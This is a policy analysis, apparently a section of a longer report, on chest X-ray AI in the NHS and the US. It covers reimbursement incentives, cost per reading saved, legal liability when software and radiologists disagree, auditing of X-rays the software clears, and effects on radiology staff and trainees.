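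The government is expanding chest X-ray AI ahead of the evidence. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), half of England's NHS trusts already have the technology, and £20 million will extend it to all of them by 2029. The department says radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously", so the two figures are not comparable. It also says more than 4 million patients received a faster diagnosis or all-clear, but does not say what they were compared with. The announcement came less than three months after LungIMPACT found no faster diagnosis from prioritisation.

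### Who pays

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for an X-ray in two parts. The first covers the machine, the room and the staff who take the picture. The second, roughly $10 for a standard two-view chest X-ray, pays a physician to interpret it and write a signed report. If software reports the X-ray without a physician, the practice cannot bill for the second part.

The fee is also the same for a normal X-ray as for a complicated one, so X-rays that are clearly normal earn a practice the most per minute. A practice whose radiologists could sign them in 12 seconds, as at Changi, would lose money by letting software clear them. It would do better to buy software that drafts the reports, have a radiologist sign them and collect the fee. American practices therefore have a financial reason to prefer software that assists, though payers could change this by creating a fee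 for autonomous software, as Medicare has for the autonomous diabetic eye test.

The incentive is weaker where radiologists earn a salary, as in the NHS. There, a cleared X-ray frees a few minutes for other work, but it saves money only if the hospital would otherwise have paid an outside company to report it. Nash and colleagues say the NHS increasingly relies on such companies.

A hospital also normally pays for the software on every X-ray, but saves a reading only on those the software clears. At a hypothetical price of £1 per X-ray, software that clears 20% costs £5 per reading saved, and software that clears 8.5%, as in the Danish hospitals, costs about £12. Only one of the 11 studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed measured cost. It found a 43.7% reduction over five months, but a hospital with different salaries and licence fees couldn't expect the same saving. The Scottish evaluation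 that Woznitza and colleagues describe found an added cost of £3.59 per X-ray.

Local testing and monitoring add to the cost of the software. For the Glasgow study, radiologists read 3,864 X-rays at least twice each. At two minutes a reading, that would take more than 250 hours, not counting the time spent settling disagreements. NICE says the software itself should be paid for with company, research or non-core NHS money, and a £21 million government fund has supported hospitals that evaluate it. The government is also piloting a shared platform for imaging AI in two NHS networks, with central monitoring after installation. In the United States, practices pay the cost themselves, and the American College of Radiology has pointed out that small practices receive no dedicated payment for it.

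### Who answers for an error

When a radiologist signs a report that repeats the software's mistake, the law mostly treats the mistake as the radiologist's own. The Royal College of Radiologists takes the same position, as do manufacturers in their instructions. In the NHS, the patient would normally claim against the trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence. The claim would depend on whether a competent reader should have seen the abnormality. A normal result from the software is at best weak evidence that the abnormality was hard to see.

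A radiologist who overrules software that was right may be more likely to be held liable. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in an invented case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About three-quarters sided with the patient when the software had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had rejected the flag. Between half and two-thirds did when the radiologist had no software or the software had also missed the abnormality, so software that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection. Telling the jurors how often the software was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist, most clearly in the brain bleed case.

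Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate, and in England a judge decides such cases without a jury. But hospitals already have many X-rays on file where the software and the signed report disagree. In LungIMPACT, they disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action on 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's summary gives 23.9% because it counts the 1,756 unreviewed X-rays as needing action.) Radiologists who overrule the software are therefore usually right.

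In 53 of the 558 patients found to have lung cancer, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the reader reported it as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, against 38 when both had called the X-ray abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by readers, and the software may have marked something unrelated to the cancer, such as an enlarged heart. A patient's lawyer would still have the stored image with the mark on it. Radiologists could best protect themselves by ordering a CT scan whenever the software flags something, but some patients would then have scans they don't need. Recording why the reader rejected the mark would be cheaper.

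If no clinician signed the report, there is no reader to hold liable for an error. Nash and colleagues find no established framework for assigning liability in this situation. Some people favour holding the manufacturer liable and others the hospital that chose to use the software, and Nash and colleagues expect courts to decide case by case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient can claim from its maker without proving negligence. The patient must still show that the software was defective. A maker could argue that its software achieved the 99% sensitivity it promised, and that this patient's missed finding was among the 1% it was expected to miss.

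The claim against the hospital may be easier. At the five NHS sites in the silent trial, radiologists spotted all 31 significant findings that the software missed. If the software had reported alone, each of those patients could have argued that an ordinary reading would have found the abnormality and that the hospital had chosen not to provide one. A hospital would want the manufacturer to share that risk by contract, as the UK's National Commission recommends, before it stopped using human readers.

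### Monitoring X-rays that nobody reads

Nash and colleagues doubt that hospitals can rely on staff to report incidents, because people seldom file reports about medical devices. They propose re-reading a random sample of X-rays, but this finds problems slowly, as the example of 1,000 GP X-rays showed. Even if the five sites of the NHS silent trial pooled their X-rays, radiologists would have to re-read about 3,200 cleared ones to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate of significant misses had doubled from one in 400. If they re-read one in ten, that would take more than two and a half years.

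Pooling audit results across hospitals would help. If software cleared 1.4 million X-rays a year across England, re-reading one in 100 would produce 3,200 results in under three months. A national audit could quickly detect a fault in a new version of the software, though not a problem with one machine at one hospital.

The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, compares software's findings with radiologists' reports. An X-ray cleared by autonomous software has no such report, so the registry could monitor autonomous products only if hospitals sent it the results of their re-readings of cleared X-rays.

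To detect drift, or gradual loss of accuracy, a hospital can use the cheaper check mentioned earlier and track the share of X-rays the software clears on each machine. This would reveal a new detector that shifts all the scores, but not a type of cancer that the software has always missed.

Patients' later diagnoses can reveal those. LungIMPACT matched X-rays with lung cancers diagnosed up to June 2025 and found that the software had called the X-rays of 55 of the 558 patients normal. Readers had reported an abnormality on 22 of the 55. Qure.ai's software was set to flag disease in the trial, not to clear X-rays, so those 22 cases don't predict how an autonomous product would perform. But the matching used records that hospitals already hold, so the similar check suggested earlier for cleared X-rays should be practical.

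### Readers and trainees

Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists will be left with only difficult X-rays, but that depends on how many normal ones the software clears. In the example of 1,000 GP X-rays, the software leaves 678 to read and raises the abnormal share from 20% to 29%. In the Danish hospitals, the share would rise from 72% to 78%. At thresholds this strict, radiologists would still see plenty of normal X-rays, but they would lose the most clearly normal ones, which are quick to read and give some relief between hard cases. A department that sets daily targets by the number of X-rays read would need to lower them. Nash and colleagues also suggest more frequent breaks, and teaching collections of normal X-rays for trainees.

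Assistive software also changes how people work. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed 16 staff in Glasgow before RADICAL introduced qXR, and 14 of them again at least five months later. Staff thought that suspicious X-rays were reaching CT sooner and that fewer cancers sat unnoticed in the backlog, but that the software flagged too much. One radiologist had asked colleagues for second opinions on young adults' X-rays after the software marked the area where the airways enter the lung, and said that without it, "I would have called it normal and just carried on."

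Another radiologist had found several cancers that the software missed, and had seen colleagues arrange CT scans based on its output without looking long enough at the image. The radiologist thought this happened because people who read few chest X-rays lack confidence. Radiologists worried most about the software's influence on less experienced readers. A radiographer was more hopeful, and said that seeing its marks straight after taking an X-ray encouraged radiographers to look for disease themselves.

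Some of the new work took place outside the reading room. Before the software was introduced, office staff objected to phoning patients to recall them for a CT scan, because they expected questions they weren't trained to answer. After it was introduced, a radiographer estimated that about one patient in ten rang in alarm to ask why they had been recalled. Patients in Steel and colleagues' discussion groups preferred a few anxious days to weeks of waiting, and were reassured that the software was not working alone.
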